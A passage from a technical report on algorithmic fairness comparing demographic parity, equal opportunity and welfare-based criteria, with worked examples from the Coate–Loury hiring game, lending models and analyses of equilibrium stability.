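Demographic parity and equal opportunity can also be read as attempts to give both groups equal welfare, under different assumptions about who benefits from acceptance. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, observe that demographic parity equalizes welfare if everyone who gets a loan benefits equally. Equal opportunity equalizes welfare if only borrowers who will repay benefit and each group's welfare is measured relative to the most it could achieve.

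A regulator who is wrong about how applicants benefit from a decision can hurt the group it wants to help. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, a bank needs a two-thirds chance of repayment to break even. In the first group, two thirds of members have a 75% chance of repaying and the rest have a 25% chance. In the second group, one third will certainly repay and the others certainly won't. Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to two thirds of the first group and one third of the second, so the second group is worse off if everyone values a loan equally. But equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay, and all of those in the second group get loans, compared with six in seven in the first. To equalize these rates as cheaply as possible, the bank refuses one in seven of the second group's good borrowers, which reduces the share of that group receiving loans from 33%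 to 29%.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the same group is worse off without the constraint under both the regulator's assumed benefits and the true ones. The regulator would need to know much more than this to calculate welfare. However, the proof assumes that each applicant's chance of repaying is fixed.

### Which criteria a concave welfare function can justify

Instead of weighting groups, one can give more weight to anyone who is badly off. A standard way to do this is the alpha-fair welfare function. If person i ends up with well-being u_i, social welfare is

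the sum of u_i^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or the sum of log u_i when α = 1.

At α = 0, social welfare is the sum of everyone's well-being. As α increases, gains to people who are worse off count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off person matters. Suppose a firm has one place and two candidates. The first has well-being of 2 and would gain 0.9 from the place, while the second has 1 and would gain 0.6. Choosing the first gives the larger sum, but choosing the second gives higher social welfare once α exceeds about 0.63.

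In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) ask which parity criteria follow from maximizing this function when the number of places is fixed. The best policy accepts the people whose selection adds most to welfare. In their model, a protected group starts with lower well-being, and the benefits of selection vary within each group.

Demographic parity is optimal for particular values of α, often fairly low ones. In one scenario, where members of the protected group benefit somewhat less from selection and the firm accepts 60% of all applicants, parity is optimal at α = 0.833. At α = 1, a common benchmark known as proportional fairness, the optimal policy usually accepts a larger share of the protected group than of the other group. Someone who cares strongly about the badly off may therefore find parity too weak.

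Parity can also select too many people from the protected group. In another scenario, selection would harm a third of that group, as when a family takes on a mortgage it cannot repay and loses its home. If the lender accepts 80% of applicants overall, parity would require it to accept 80% of the protected group, including some people the loan would harm, and no value of α would justify this.

For equal opportunity, which Chen and colleagues call equalized odds, the result depends on how many places there are:

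- With fewer places than qualified applicants, equal opportunity is generally optimal at a lower α than demographic parity, so it reflects a weaker concern for the badly off.
- With exactly as many places as qualified applicants, it holds only if the firm accepts all the qualified and nobody else. It then requires nothing beyond accuracy.
- With more places, every qualified applicant gets in under nearly any policy, so the criterion has almost no effect.

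Predictive parity makes a difference mainly in the last case, which Chen and colleagues consider rather uncommon.

These results assume that the firm accepts qualified applicants before unqualified ones within each group, which it cannot do reliably when it sees only a noisy score. The model also leaves out the firm's profit and treats qualifications as fixed. To use an alpha-fair function in the hiring game, one would have to subtract each applicant's investment cost from u_i. The people who end up worst off relative to where they started are then those who invest and are turned away, 128 in every 1,000 members of group B in the discriminatory equilibrium. One would also have to decide whether to apply the function to people's expected well-being when they invest or to their actual outcomes. Only the second choice gives extra weight to the bad luck of being turned away after investing.

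### Measures used in place of welfare

Welfare is hard to measure, so many comparisons use something simpler. The running example shows how far apart the results can be.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 76% | 84% |
| Unqualified among the accepted | 22% | 31% |
| Qualified and accepted, share of group | 50% | 7% |
| Welfare per member | 0.79 | 0.09 |

Accuracy is higher for group B, even though its members are far worse off, because few of them qualify and the firm is usually right to reject them. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare equilibria with different qualification rates, though it can be a reasonable guide to profit when the set of applicants is fixed.

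Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, find a similar problem in a simulation with US credit scores. In one deliberately extreme case, a default lowers a borrower's score and nothing can raise it. When the lender gives more weight to fairness, it accepts more Black applicants who are likely to default. Their average chance of repaying falls, yet the lender's accuracy improves when the same people apply again, because it correctly rejects more of them. The lender's gains and losses on the loans it makes show no such improvement.

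The number of qualified people accepted is a closer measure of welfare. When an unqualified hire adds nothing to the sum, as in the example, welfare is twice the share of applicants who are qualified and accepted, minus investment costs. Counting qualified hires can still be misleading when investment costs are high or unqualified hires do serious harm.

The default rate is a flawed measure of welfare because a lender can bring it to zero by making no loans. The crime rate, often used in models of policing, leaves out the harm to people wrongly treated as offenders. It corresponds to the share of people who do not qualify, so minimizing it means making the incentive to qualify as strong as possible, regardless of that harm. In the hiring example, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 both lead 60% of a group to qualify, but the stricter one rejects more people, and welfare is 0.68 instead of 0.79.

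*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) judges lending rules by the change in a group's average credit score. A borrower's score rises after repayment, falls after default, and does not change after rejection. If repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, a loan raises the expected score when the chance of repayment is above 67%. A bank that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance of 83% to break even. Lending to people between these two figures raises their expected scores but loses the bank money, while lending to people below 67% hurts both.

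Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is the more cautious party, as in these numbers. An unconstrained bank then never lowers a group's average score, but a bank under demographic parity or equal opportunity may lower it. The risk is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less money by lending more to that group than by lending less to the majority. Neither criterion is always better for the group's average score. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, as in Ben-Porat and colleagues' example.

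Whether a loan does harm depends on what happens to people who do not get one. In their main simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that rejection lowers a score by 50 points. With the same gain of 75 points for repayment and loss of 150 for default, a loan then gives a higher expected score than a rejection if the chance of repayment is at least 44%. They also find that a fairer policy can be better for both the lender and the worse-off group. In this setting, if a lender gave the worse-off group's rejection rate a weight below about 0.19, on a scale where 1 means that nothing else counts, some larger weight would have reduced both its losses and the number of people it rejected from that group, because borrowers who repay become better customers. But when the goal was equal rejection rates, the lender also turned away more white applicants, and its losses were lowest with no weight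 on fairness.

A credit score is a partial measure of well-being. It leaves out what the borrower did with the money, and an average counts ten points at the bottom of the scale the same as ten at the top. Borrowers in both studies also make no choices, so there is no investment cost to subtract. Liu and colleagues note that many of their results would hold for any measure of well-being that changes in the same way. They suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's outcome directly while limiting the bank's lost profit, which is close to maximizing a weighted sum.

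### The case against a single sum

Some critics object to adding up welfare at all. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls argued that summing welfare fails to account for the separateness of persons, because it allows a large loss to one person as long as others gain enough in total. In the hiring game, total welfare can be higher when a small group is left in a bad equilibrium, if the majority gains enough from it.

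A related objection is that the sum ignores applicants' rights. An applicant may feel wronged if the firm rejects her by coin toss to match her group's error rates to another group's, however much the rule benefits others. Many people also think that someone who has worked to become qualified deserves the job more than someone who has not. The applicants' part of the sum does not reflect this view, because giving a qualified applicant's place to an unqualified one would leave applicants' total rewards unchanged and reduce only the firm's profit.

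Under a given rule, whether an applicant qualifies depends only on c/ω, the cost relative to the reward. If both c and ω were ten times as large for every member of group B, they would behave the same way and the equilibrium would not change, but their welfare would count ten times as much in the sum. An analyst therefore cannot use data on who qualifies to determine how to compare one group's gains with another's.

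Welfarists, who judge policies only by how well off people are, can answer the distributional objection with group weights and concave functions. To the objection about desert, they can reply that rewarding qualified applicants more often gives people a reason to qualify, so the sum already favours it to the extent that it does some good. They can also count the distress caused by unequal treatment as a loss of welfare. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* suggests that a government concerned with distribution can justifiably compare welfare between people. A regulator who imposes parity already makes such comparisons through the weights that parity implies.

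Their strongest argument is that ignoring welfare can leave everyone worse off. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019), also by Hu and Chen, finds that how well a classifier meets a parity criterion does not reliably show how well off each group is. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that tightening a constraint in Hu and Chen's model can make both groups worse off. A criterion is hard to defend on behalf of a disadvantaged group if that group would be better off without it.

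This argument works only where every group loses. If one group gains and another loses, someone who believes in rights can still object to adding up welfare across groups, and will not accept that a right is just another preference to include in the total. An analyst can narrow the disagreement by reporting each group's welfare and the firm's profit separately, along with the weights at which the ranking of the rules changes. A rule that is better than the others for both groups and the firm ranks first under any positive weights.

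## Why a smaller gap between groups can mean lower welfare

In the hiring game, the rule with the smallest gap in selection rates often doesn't have the highest welfare, although the gap is much easier to measure than welfare. Two groups can have equal selection rates because both are in a bad equilibrium. Their rates can also be equal in a patronizing equilibrium, where one group faces a lower standard and invests less. Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test simple enough to work through in full.

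### A test with three results

The test has three results: pass, unclear and fail. Qualified applicants never fail and unqualified applicants never pass. A qualified applicant gets an unclear result with probability 0.3, and an unqualified one with probability 0.2. Coate and Loury suggest these two figures in a footnote but solve the example in symbols. The payoffs and all the results below are new to this report, but the calculations use Coate and Loury's formulas.

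Acceptance is worth ω = 0.9 to an applicant. The firm gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 3 on an unqualified one. The costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, so the share of a group that qualifies equals its incentive to qualify. Group A makes up 95% of applicants and group B 5%.

An unconstrained firm accepts everyone who passes and nobody who fails, because those results leave no doubt. It only has to decide about the unclear ones. If a share π of the group is qualified, an applicant with an unclear result is qualified with probability

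0.3π / [0.3π + 0.2(1 − π)].

The firm needs this to be at least 75% to break even, which requires π to be at least two thirds. It therefore chooses between two standards for each group:

- **Lenient:** accept passes and unclear results. The TPR is 100% and the FPR is 20%, so the incentive is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 72% of the group qualify.
- **Strict:** accept passes only. The TPR is 70% and the FPR is zero, so the incentive is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 63% qualify.

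Since 72% is above two thirds and 63% is below it, each standard is the firm's best choice given how many people qualify in response. Either standard can therefore be an equilibrium for a group. In the discriminatory equilibrium, the firm applies the lenient standard to group A, accepting 77.6% of it, and the strict standard to group B, accepting 44.1%.

### How parity leads the firm to patronize

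Now suppose a regulator requires demographic parity. The firm can turn away some members of group A who have unclear results, or it can accept more of group B. Turning away one such member of group A costs the firm 0.18 in expected profit, while accepting a member of group B who failed costs it 3. But group A is 19 times as large, so the firm would have to turn away 19 of its members, at a total cost of about 3.4, to narrow the gap as much as accepting one more member of group B would. The firm therefore loses less by keeping its decisions for group A the same and accepting applicants from group B who failed. This holds as long as group B makes up less than about 5.6% of applicants.

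At first 63% of group B are still qualified, and the firm reaches parity by accepting everyone in the group who passes or gets an unclear result, plus 24% of those who fail. A qualified member of group B is now certain to be accepted, and an unqualified one has a 39% chance. The incentive drops to 0.54, so only 54% of the group qualify in the next round. More then fail the test, and the firm has to accept a larger share of them to keep the selection rates equal. The qualification rate falls to 44%, then 36%, and eventually settles at 28%. By then the firm accepts 61% of those who fail.

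Parity also permits an equilibrium in which the firm is lenient with both groups and 72% of each qualify, but this equilibrium is unstable in the example. If the firm believes that group B is even slightly less qualified than group A, it accepts a few failing applicants from group B, which discourages investment and makes the difference grow. Coate and Loury prove that patronizing equilibria can also occur with smooth distributions of scores and costs, not only with three test results.

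Under parity, the firm correctly believes that 28% of group B are qualified, down from 63%, even though parity was supposed to correct its low opinion of the group. The group's gains would also end if the regulator withdrew the requirement. The firm would go back to the strict standard, and group B would return to a 63% qualification rate and a 44.1% selection rate.

### Four outcomes compared

The next table shows average welfare for members of a group under each standard, with applicants' gains net of investment costs.

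| Standard | Applicant's gain | Firm's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.439 | 0.552 | 0.991 |
| Strict | 0.198 | 0.441 | 0.639 |
| Patronizing | 0.659 | −1.208 | −0.549 |

The table below combines the two groups' welfare, weighted by group size. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for group A. The last two rows show equilibria in which everyone faces the same standard. A colour-blind rule, equal opportunity or equalized odds would each lead to a single standard here, because the test is equally informative about both groups. Which of the two equilibria arises depends on the firm's initial beliefs.

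| Outcome | Qualified | Accepted | TPR | FPR | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, discriminatory | 72% / 63% | 77.6% / 44.1% | 100% / 70% | 20% / 0% | 0.974 |
| Demographic parity, patronizing | 72% / 28% | 77.6% / 77.6% | 100% / 100% | 20% / 69% | 0.914 |
| Common standard, good equilibrium | 72% / 72% | 77.6% / 77.6% | 100% / 100% | 20% / 20% | 0.991 |
| Common standard, bad equilibrium | 63% / 63% | 44.1% / 44.1% | 70% / 70% | 0% / 0% | 0.639 |

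The outcomes with the highest and lowest welfare both have no gap of any kind between the groups. The discriminatory equilibrium has the second-highest welfare, despite a gap of 33.5 percentage points in selection rates. Ranking the outcomes by the gap in qualification rates works no better. It would put the patronizing outcome last but still tie the bad common equilibrium with the good one.

The table also shows how an audit could miss the problem. A regulator who checks the patronizing outcome for equal opportunity finds a TPR of 100% in both groups. Of the rates in the table, only the FPR and the qualification rate reveal the problem. The firm will also notice it once people start work, because 93% of its hires from group A are qualified but only 36% of its hires from group B are. In the discriminatory equilibrium, all of its hires from group B are qualified.

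A firm that only had to meet equal opportunity would not reach this outcome. No qualified applicant fails the test, so accepting people who fail does not raise the true positive rate. It would be a mistake to require demographic parity and then treat equal true positive rates as evidence that the requirement is working well.

Parity would also appear beneficial in this case in a study of a fixed set of applicants. If 63% of group B stayed qualified, parity would raise welfare per member from 0.639 to 0.692, because applicants' gains would exceed the firm's losses. Welfare falls to −0.549 only because fewer people qualify.

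### Who gains from the patronizing outcome

Moving from the discriminatory equilibrium to the patronizing one raises the average gain of group B members from 0.198 to 0.659, partly because the firm accepts more of them and partly because fewer of them invest in qualifying. Nothing changes for group A. The firm loses 1.649 per member of group B, about 3.6 times the increase in their average gain. Someone who weights group B's gains at least that heavily relative to profit should therefore prefer the patronizing outcome to the discriminatory one. They would need a weight of at least 8 to prefer it to the good common equilibrium.

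Even a very high weight on group B is not a strong argument for patronizing it. If the firm instead paid every member of the group 0.461 regardless of test result, the group would gain as much as it does under parity, the firm would lose less than a third as much, and no one's incentive to qualify would change. But the payment would not give them the job, which may bring experience or standing that ω does not fully capture.

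The gains are also uneven within the group. People whose cost of qualifying is below 0.28 qualify under either standard and gain 0.27. People whose cost is above 0.63 qualify under neither and gain 0.62, because the firm now accepts 69% of them. So the largest gains go to people who don't qualify under either standard, which strengthens the earlier objection about desert.

No member of group B loses here, partly because wages are fixed. Fang and Moro point out that if the firm lowers a group's standard and pays the same wage for the same job, the group can only benefit. They also describe a version in which the group may lose because wages are competitive, and firms pay workers just below the standard for the better job about the same as workers just above it. When firms lower group B's standard, a member who just meets it is less likely to be qualified and so earns less, which also lowers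 the pay of those who stay in the simpler job. Stronger incentives to invest may or may not offset this.

People may still care about the gap in selection rates for its own sake. Loury, who developed the hiring game with Coate, gives an example in *Why Should We Care About Racial Inequality Per Se*, a 1999 article published by Santa Clara University. A governor who appoints only white men as judges may damage the legitimacy of the courts, in which everyone has a stake. The sum of applicants' gains and profit does not include the benefit of that legitimacy. In the hiring example, equal representation would have to be worth about 0.06 per applicant to make up for the lower welfare of the patronizing outcome compared with the discriminatory one. It is possible that equal representation is worth that much for judges, but less likely for most jobs.

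But the good common equilibrium has the same selection rates and higher welfare, so patronizing group B for the sake of representation is justified only if the regulator cannot reach that equilibrium. The regulator could reach it with the kind of direct reward that Coate and Loury prefer to quotas. Here a bonus of 0.06 for each accepted member of group B is enough. Under the strict standard, the bonus raises the group's qualification rate from 63% to just over 67%, and the firm then starts to accept unclear results. The regulator can then phase out the bonus, because 72% of the group now qualify without it.

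Coate and Loury note that a bonus does not work if the firm accepts nobody from a group, because no one in the group expects to receive it, however large it is. They think affirmative action may then be the only way to make progress.

*Why Should We Care About Group Inequality?* (1987), also by Loury, begins with what he calls the most obvious reason to care, that inequality between groups is an outward sign that people are oppressed because of their group identity. The discriminatory equilibrium fits this description fairly well, since the groups start out identical and the firm's own standard holds group B back. But if the gap matters because of its cause, a policy has to remove that cause. The patronizing rule equalizes selection rates while giving the firm better grounds than before for its low opinion of group B.

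### Equality that helps nobody

Parity may also leave both groups worse off even when it removes every gap between them. Coate and Loury warn in a footnote that this may happen when parity ends a stereotype by lowering employers' opinion of the favoured group.

The three-result test can produce a similar outcome if group B is larger. Suppose group B makes up 80% of applicants, and the groups start in the discriminatory equilibrium. The firm now loses less by turning away members of group A with unclear results than by accepting many more members of group B. At first it accepts 50.4% of each group, so group B gains. But group A's incentive drops to 0.63, and its qualification rate soon falls to 63%. The firm then has no reason to be lenient with anyone, and both groups end up under the strict standard.

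All three disparities are now zero, but nobody is better off. Group B has the same selection rate (44.1%) and average gain (0.198) as at the start. Group A's average gain has fallen from 0.439 to 0.198, and the firm also earns less.

Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field has defaulted to strict egalitarianism, which judges justice only by equality, and that enforcing group fairness this way causes avoidable harm to everyone involved. It illustrates the objection with people on a boat who will all die unless some go overboard, so keeping everyone on board treats them equally but saves nobody.

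Not every loss to the advantaged group is levelling down. Moro and Norman (2003) study a labour market in which groups with the same abilities may specialize in different jobs. In their model, achieving parity may require making the dominant group worse off. If the other group gains, the policy redistributes between the groups, and the levelling-down objection does not apply. A regulator therefore has to look at how each group's welfare changes as well as the gap between them.

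Most egalitarians regard equality as one value among several, so they can say that levelling down makes things better in one respect, even when nobody gains, and still oppose it overall. Critics answer that an outcome cannot be better in any respect if it is better for no one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* cites Brown's response that these critics need to explain what it means for one thing to be better than another in a respect.

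The dispute matters less if equality is weighed against other values, because one can then ask how much equality would have to be worth to justify the loss of welfare. When group B makes up 80% of applicants, the move to the bad common equilibrium lowers welfare by 0.07 per applicant, or 0.09 per member of group B, which is about a tenth of the value of being accepted. A person could reasonably think that not belonging to a group that employers correctly consider less qualified is worth that much, particularly if the stereotype affects how landlords, lenders or police treat its members. When group B makes up only 5% of applicants, the same equality would have to be worth 6.7 per member of the group, or over seven times the value of being accepted, and very few people would value it that highly.

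### When a tighter constraint makes things worse

A fairness constraint can do harm even if applicants don't respond to it. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen find that a tighter constraint can hurt both groups when a classifier decides about a fixed set of people.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum of each person's features and accepts those whose sum is above a cut-off. A constraint limits how strongly a person's distance from the cut-off can be associated with their group. Researchers use this association as a stand-in for a gap between groups because it makes the calculation easier. Hu and Chen gradually tighten the constraint and measure each group's welfare by how many of its members the classifier accepts.

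Over some ranges, tightening the fairness constraint changes the classifier's weights without changing any decisions. No applicant benefits, and the classifier does worse on the error it is trained to minimize. At other points, sometimes the only change is that an applicant who was accepted is now rejected. That applicant's group is worse off, the other group is no better off, and the classifier's error again increases. Hu and Chen show that always choosing the tighter constraint therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, which requires a planner to prefer one option to another if everyone affected does.

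One test used a standard set of US census records, with men and women as the two groups. As the fairness constraint tightened, each group's welfare sometimes rose and sometimes fell. At some levels, loosening the constraint raised the welfare of both men and women and also improved the classifier's performance.

This seems to conflict with the theorem of Ben-Porat and colleagues that a constraint requiring equal welfare cannot hurt the disadvantaged group if the regulator correctly identifies that group. They reason that a bank makes less profit from a group if it moves away from its preferred level of lending in either direction. If it has to give both groups the same welfare, the most profitable level therefore lies between the two levels it would choose freely. The disadvantaged group gains or stays where it is, and every member who would have got a loan without the constraint still gets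 one.

The difference probably comes from what the decision-maker can do. Ben-Porat and colleagues' bank knows each borrower's chance of repaying and can use a separate rule for each group, so it can lend more to one group without changing its decisions about the other. Hu and Chen's classifier must use one set of weights for everyone, and its constraint is only a proxy for the gap between groups. A change that brings the groups closer on this proxy can therefore have side effects on people in both. Ben-Porat and colleagues also show that forbidding the bank to use group membership can hurt both groups, which supports this explanation.

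Even the bank in Ben-Porat and colleagues' model can harm the group that a constraint is supposed to protect if the regulator misjudges how people benefit from loans, as in the earlier lending example. They show that if the regulator's estimate of each person's benefit is wrong by at most a factor of α, the constraint helps the right group whenever one group's estimated welfare is more than α² times the other's. If estimates can be off by a factor of 1.5, for example, this guarantee requires one group to seem more than 2.25 times as well off as the other.

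That guarantee no longer holds once applicants respond. In the example where group B makes up 80% of applicants, parity at first raises the group's selection rate from 44.1% to 50.4%, as the theorem implies. The rate then falls back to 44.1% as fewer members of group A qualify and the firm becomes stricter with them.

People who care about gaps between groups can accept all of this. Loury distinguishes criticizing a particular policy from rejecting its goal, and complains that opponents of affirmative action often move from the first to the second. A regulator who equalizes the wrong quantity, or uses a poor proxy for the right one, should measure the gap better. Hu and Chen themselves accept that some reasons to limit inequality fall outside a utilitarian calculation.

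The Pareto principle also leaves plenty of room for those reasons. Choosing the fairest of the Pareto optimal policies, as Viviano and Bradic propose, would exclude the tighter constraints that Hu and Chen criticize. It would not exclude the patronizing equilibrium in favor of the discriminatory one, because group B prefers to be patronized. Choosing between those two still requires deciding how much the gap matters compared with profit.

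### When unequal treatment is efficient

The case is harder for egalitarians when identical groups would together produce more if treated differently. In *Statistical Discrimination and Efficiency*, Norman (2003) asks whether a planner maximizing total welfare would ever treat them differently. He finds that unequal treatment can reduce the number of workers in the wrong job but can also raise the cost of investment, so the answer depends on which effect is larger.

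When the groups differ in their share of qualified workers, group membership helps the planner predict who is qualified, so fewer workers end up in the wrong job. Suppose a test gives the right result two thirds of the time. If half of each group is qualified, a worker with a high score has a 67% chance of being qualified. If instead 75% of group A and 25% of group B are qualified, the chance is 86% for a high scorer in group A and 40% for one in group B. If everyone in group A is qualified and nobody in group B is, the planner can fill the skilled jobs correctly without a test.

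But concentrating investment in one group raises the total cost, because its high-cost members must invest while low-cost members of the other group do not. With two equally large groups and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost per worker is 0.125 if the lower-cost half of each group qualifies, and 0.25 if everyone in group A and no one in group B does.

The efficiency gain can be large enough to benefit everyone if skilled and unskilled workers make each other more productive. Fang and Moro give an example in which output is √(C × S), where C is the amount of skilled labour in complex jobs and S is the amount of labour in simple jobs. Half the workers in each of two equally large groups can qualify for free, and the other half at a cost of 0.1. If the planner has to treat the groups alike, the best outcome is for everyone to qualify and half of all workers to do each job.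 Output per worker is then 0.5 and the average investment cost is 0.05, which leaves 0.45 per worker.

Half of those workers do simple jobs and have no use for their qualification. The planner can avoid this waste by having only group A qualify and giving group B all the simple jobs. Output stays at 0.5, but investment costs only 0.025. Fang and Moro's printed wages add up to more than the output, but their conclusion holds with lower wages. If members of group B earn 0.5 each, and members of group A earn 0.75 with a high score and nothing with a low one, group A is as well off as before and group B is better off on average.

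This does not justify the discriminatory equilibrium in the three-result example. The groups in that example do not affect each other, so identical groups have the same best standard and treating them differently gains nothing.

Equal treatment can also be more efficient. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz in which a group with a noisier test invests less in skill. Each extra unit of skill costs more than the last, so unequal investment is wasteful. If each worker's cost is half the square of the units acquired, the total cost is 5 when one worker acquires three units and another acquires one, but 4 when each acquires two. In that model, banning the use of group membership generally improves efficiency, though Lundberg and Startz caution that the result depends on the details.

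Norman's planner can also set everyone's pay, so the planner can compensate the group that does the simple jobs. Employers have no particular reason to do this. Fang and Moro report that, in a model where total output is the sum of what each worker produces, the planner can get the efficiency gain only by taking resources from the group that invests less in skills and giving them to the group that invests more.

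Even where compensation happens, it may not justify the arrangement. The planner chooses which group will have no skilled workers, and the choice is arbitrary because the groups are identical. A talented member of group B who wants a complex job cannot get one, and being paid as much as others may not make up for that. Anyone who thinks it wrong to limit people's prospects because of their group will object even if every member of group B earns more.

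The unequal arrangement may also have lasting effects that a one-generation model leaves out. Coate and Loury mention an argument from *Why Should We Care About Group Inequality?* that people's earning ability depends partly on the community they grow up in, so segregation can preserve differences between equally able groups for a long time. In Fang and Moro's example, the unequal arrangement saves 0.025 per worker but halves the number of qualified people. If each qualified person brings the next generation benefits worth more than 0.05, half the cost of qualifying for high-cost workers, the planner does better to treat the groups alike.

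## Which equilibrium assumptions decide the ranking

A fairness criterion often allows several equilibria, so an analyst who reports a single welfare figure for it has chosen among them. The figure also depends on assumptions about how the firm and applicants reach equilibrium, whether the firm can commit to its rule in advance, and who sets the reward for acceptance. Each of these can change which criterion has the highest welfare.

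### Best, worst and current equilibria

When the firm is free to choose its threshold for a group, an equilibrium in which a larger share of that group's applicants are qualified is better for everyone, as Fang and Moro note. To prove this, take two equilibria with qualification rates π and π′, where π′ > π.

1. Suppose the firm kept the threshold from the first equilibrium after the rate rose to π′. It would accept more qualified and fewer unqualified applicants, so its profit would rise. Choosing the best threshold for π′ can only add to this.
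2. The firm's threshold is lower at π′, which gives both qualified and unqualified applicants a better chance of acceptance. Applicants who make the same choice as before are therefore better off, and those who change their choice do so because they gain even more.

The proof fails if a requirement stops the firm from choosing freely. In the patronizing equilibrium, for instance, members of group B gain even though fewer of them qualify.

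Comparing two rules across two groups gives no such simple ranking. The following invented case uses the score and payoffs of the running example, with two equally large groups. In group A, 80% of applicants can qualify at no cost. In group B, 20% can qualify at no cost and another 20% at a cost of 0.40. For everyone else, qualifying costs too much to be worthwhile under any threshold.

With separate thresholds, the firm uses 0.2 for group A. Group B has two stable equilibria, one with a threshold of 0.6 and 40% qualified, the other with a threshold of 0.8 and 20% qualified. If the firm must use one threshold for everyone, the only equilibrium is at 0.4. Even if the firm initially believes that 20% of group B qualify, the average over both groups is 50%. That leads to a threshold of 0.5 and an incentive of 0.50, so the people with a cost of 0.40 qualify.

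| Rule | Group B qualified | Welfare, A / B | Welfare per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, better equilibrium | 40% | 1.54 / 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Separate thresholds, worse equilibrium | 20% | 1.54 / 0.14 | 0.84 |
| One threshold | 40% | 1.34 / 0.59 | 0.97 |

Separate thresholds give slightly higher welfare if the analyst compares the best equilibrium under each rule, but clearly lower welfare if the analyst compares the worst. If the analyst starts from the firm's current beliefs, separate thresholds give higher welfare when the firm believes that more than about 28% of group B qualify, and lower welfare otherwise. If the analyst is unsure which equilibrium will occur and assigns probabilities, separate thresholds have higher expected welfare only if group B has at least an 89% chance of reaching its better equilibrium.

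Which equilibria to compare depends on what the regulator can do and what it wants to learn. Comparing the best equilibria makes sense for a regulator that can shift expectations, perhaps with a temporary bonus. A regulator that wants a guarantee should compare the worst equilibria, and one that wants a forecast needs to know what firms believe now.

In the original running example, the best equilibrium is the same with and without equalized odds, and so is the worst. The two rules therefore differ only in where they lead from a given starting point. If that starting point is the discriminatory equilibrium, imposing equalized odds raises welfare from 0.44 to 0.79 when the groups are equally large, but lowers it from 0.23 to 0.09 when group A makes up a fifth of applicants.

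Some models include a process that selects the equilibrium. Fang and Moro describe one by Blume (2006) in which firms experiment and learn about each group from the workers they happen to get. Several patterns of discrimination are possible, but for almost any set of parameters only one predominates in the long run.

The choice also matters less as the score improves. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, prove this for an almost perfect score. Suppose some rule rejects at most 1% of qualified applicants and accepts at most 1% of unqualified ones, and the firm gains 1 from each qualified hire and loses 1 on each unqualified hire. That rule earns the firm at least π − 0.01 per applicant, so the rule the firm picks must earn at least as much. If π is between 10% and 90%, this requires TPR − FPR to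 be at least 0.9. Applicants therefore always have at least 90% of the largest possible incentive, and the bad equilibria in that range disappear. The theorem also requires a cost distribution that keeps π in the range from one round to the next.

### How the firm and applicants adjust

Liu and colleagues spell out the adjustment process. In each round, the firm observes the current qualification rate and chooses its best rule for it, and a new batch of applicants then responds to that rule. If β(π) is the value of TPR − FPR under the firm's best rule, next round's rate is

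Φ(π) = G(ω × β(π)).

At an equilibrium, Φ(π) = π. If the current rate is off by a small amount d, the next one will be off by about Φ′(π) × d. The error shrinks, and the equilibrium is stable, if

|Φ′(π)| = |ω × G′(ωβ(π)) × β′(π)| < 1.

The version of this test printed in the paper compares G′ with |β′| instead, which does not follow from the chain rule.

The test applies easily to the running example's score if costs are spread evenly between 0 and m. Then Φ(π) = 2π(1 − π)/m, the equilibrium is at π = 1 − m/2, and the slope there is 2 − 2/m. With m = 0.7, the equilibrium rate is 65% and the slope is −0.86, so the rate overshoots in alternate directions, by less each time, and converges to 65%.

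With m = 0.6, the equilibrium rate is 70%, but the slope is −1.33, so the rate ends up alternating between 83% and 47% instead of settling at 70%. When 83% of applicants qualify, the firm lowers its threshold to 0.17, and acceptance becomes so easy that many people in the next batch don't bother to qualify. The firm then raises the threshold to 0.53, and most people qualify again. Welfare averages 0.92 per applicant over this cycle, compared with 1.13 at the equilibrium, so using the equilibrium figure would overstate welfare by nearly a quarter.

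With the same numbers, a subsidy can lower welfare. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a single group, lowering the cost of qualifying always creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, even if the score is imperfect. They don't prove that applicants and the firm will reach it. Cutting every cost by a seventh takes m from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises the equilibrium rate from 65% to 70%. But the actual rate then alternates around an average of 65%, and welfare falls from 0.99 to 0.92, even before subtracting the cost of the subsidy. In their simulations with credit scores, Liu and colleagues also found a cycle when they lowered one group's average cost far enough.

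Whether a cycle like this occurs depends on how fast the firm revises its beliefs. If the firm moves only halfway towards the latest figure each round, the slope becomes (1 − 1.33)/2, or −0.17, and the rate settles at 70%. An analyst therefore needs evidence about how firms update their beliefs before ruling out an equilibrium with a steep negative slope. Slower revision doesn't stabilize a crossing with a slope above 1, such as the one at 30% in the running example, because errors there grow in the same direction every round.

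### One rule for groups with different scores

Coate and Loury assume that the score means the same thing in both groups. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption and find that equilibria with equal qualification rates tend to be unstable when the firm has to use one rule for everyone.

In their simplest case, the score perfectly separates qualified from unqualified applicants within each group, with a dividing line of 0.4 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2. Qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly above their group's line, and unqualified applicants' scores evenly below it. The reward is 0.6, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

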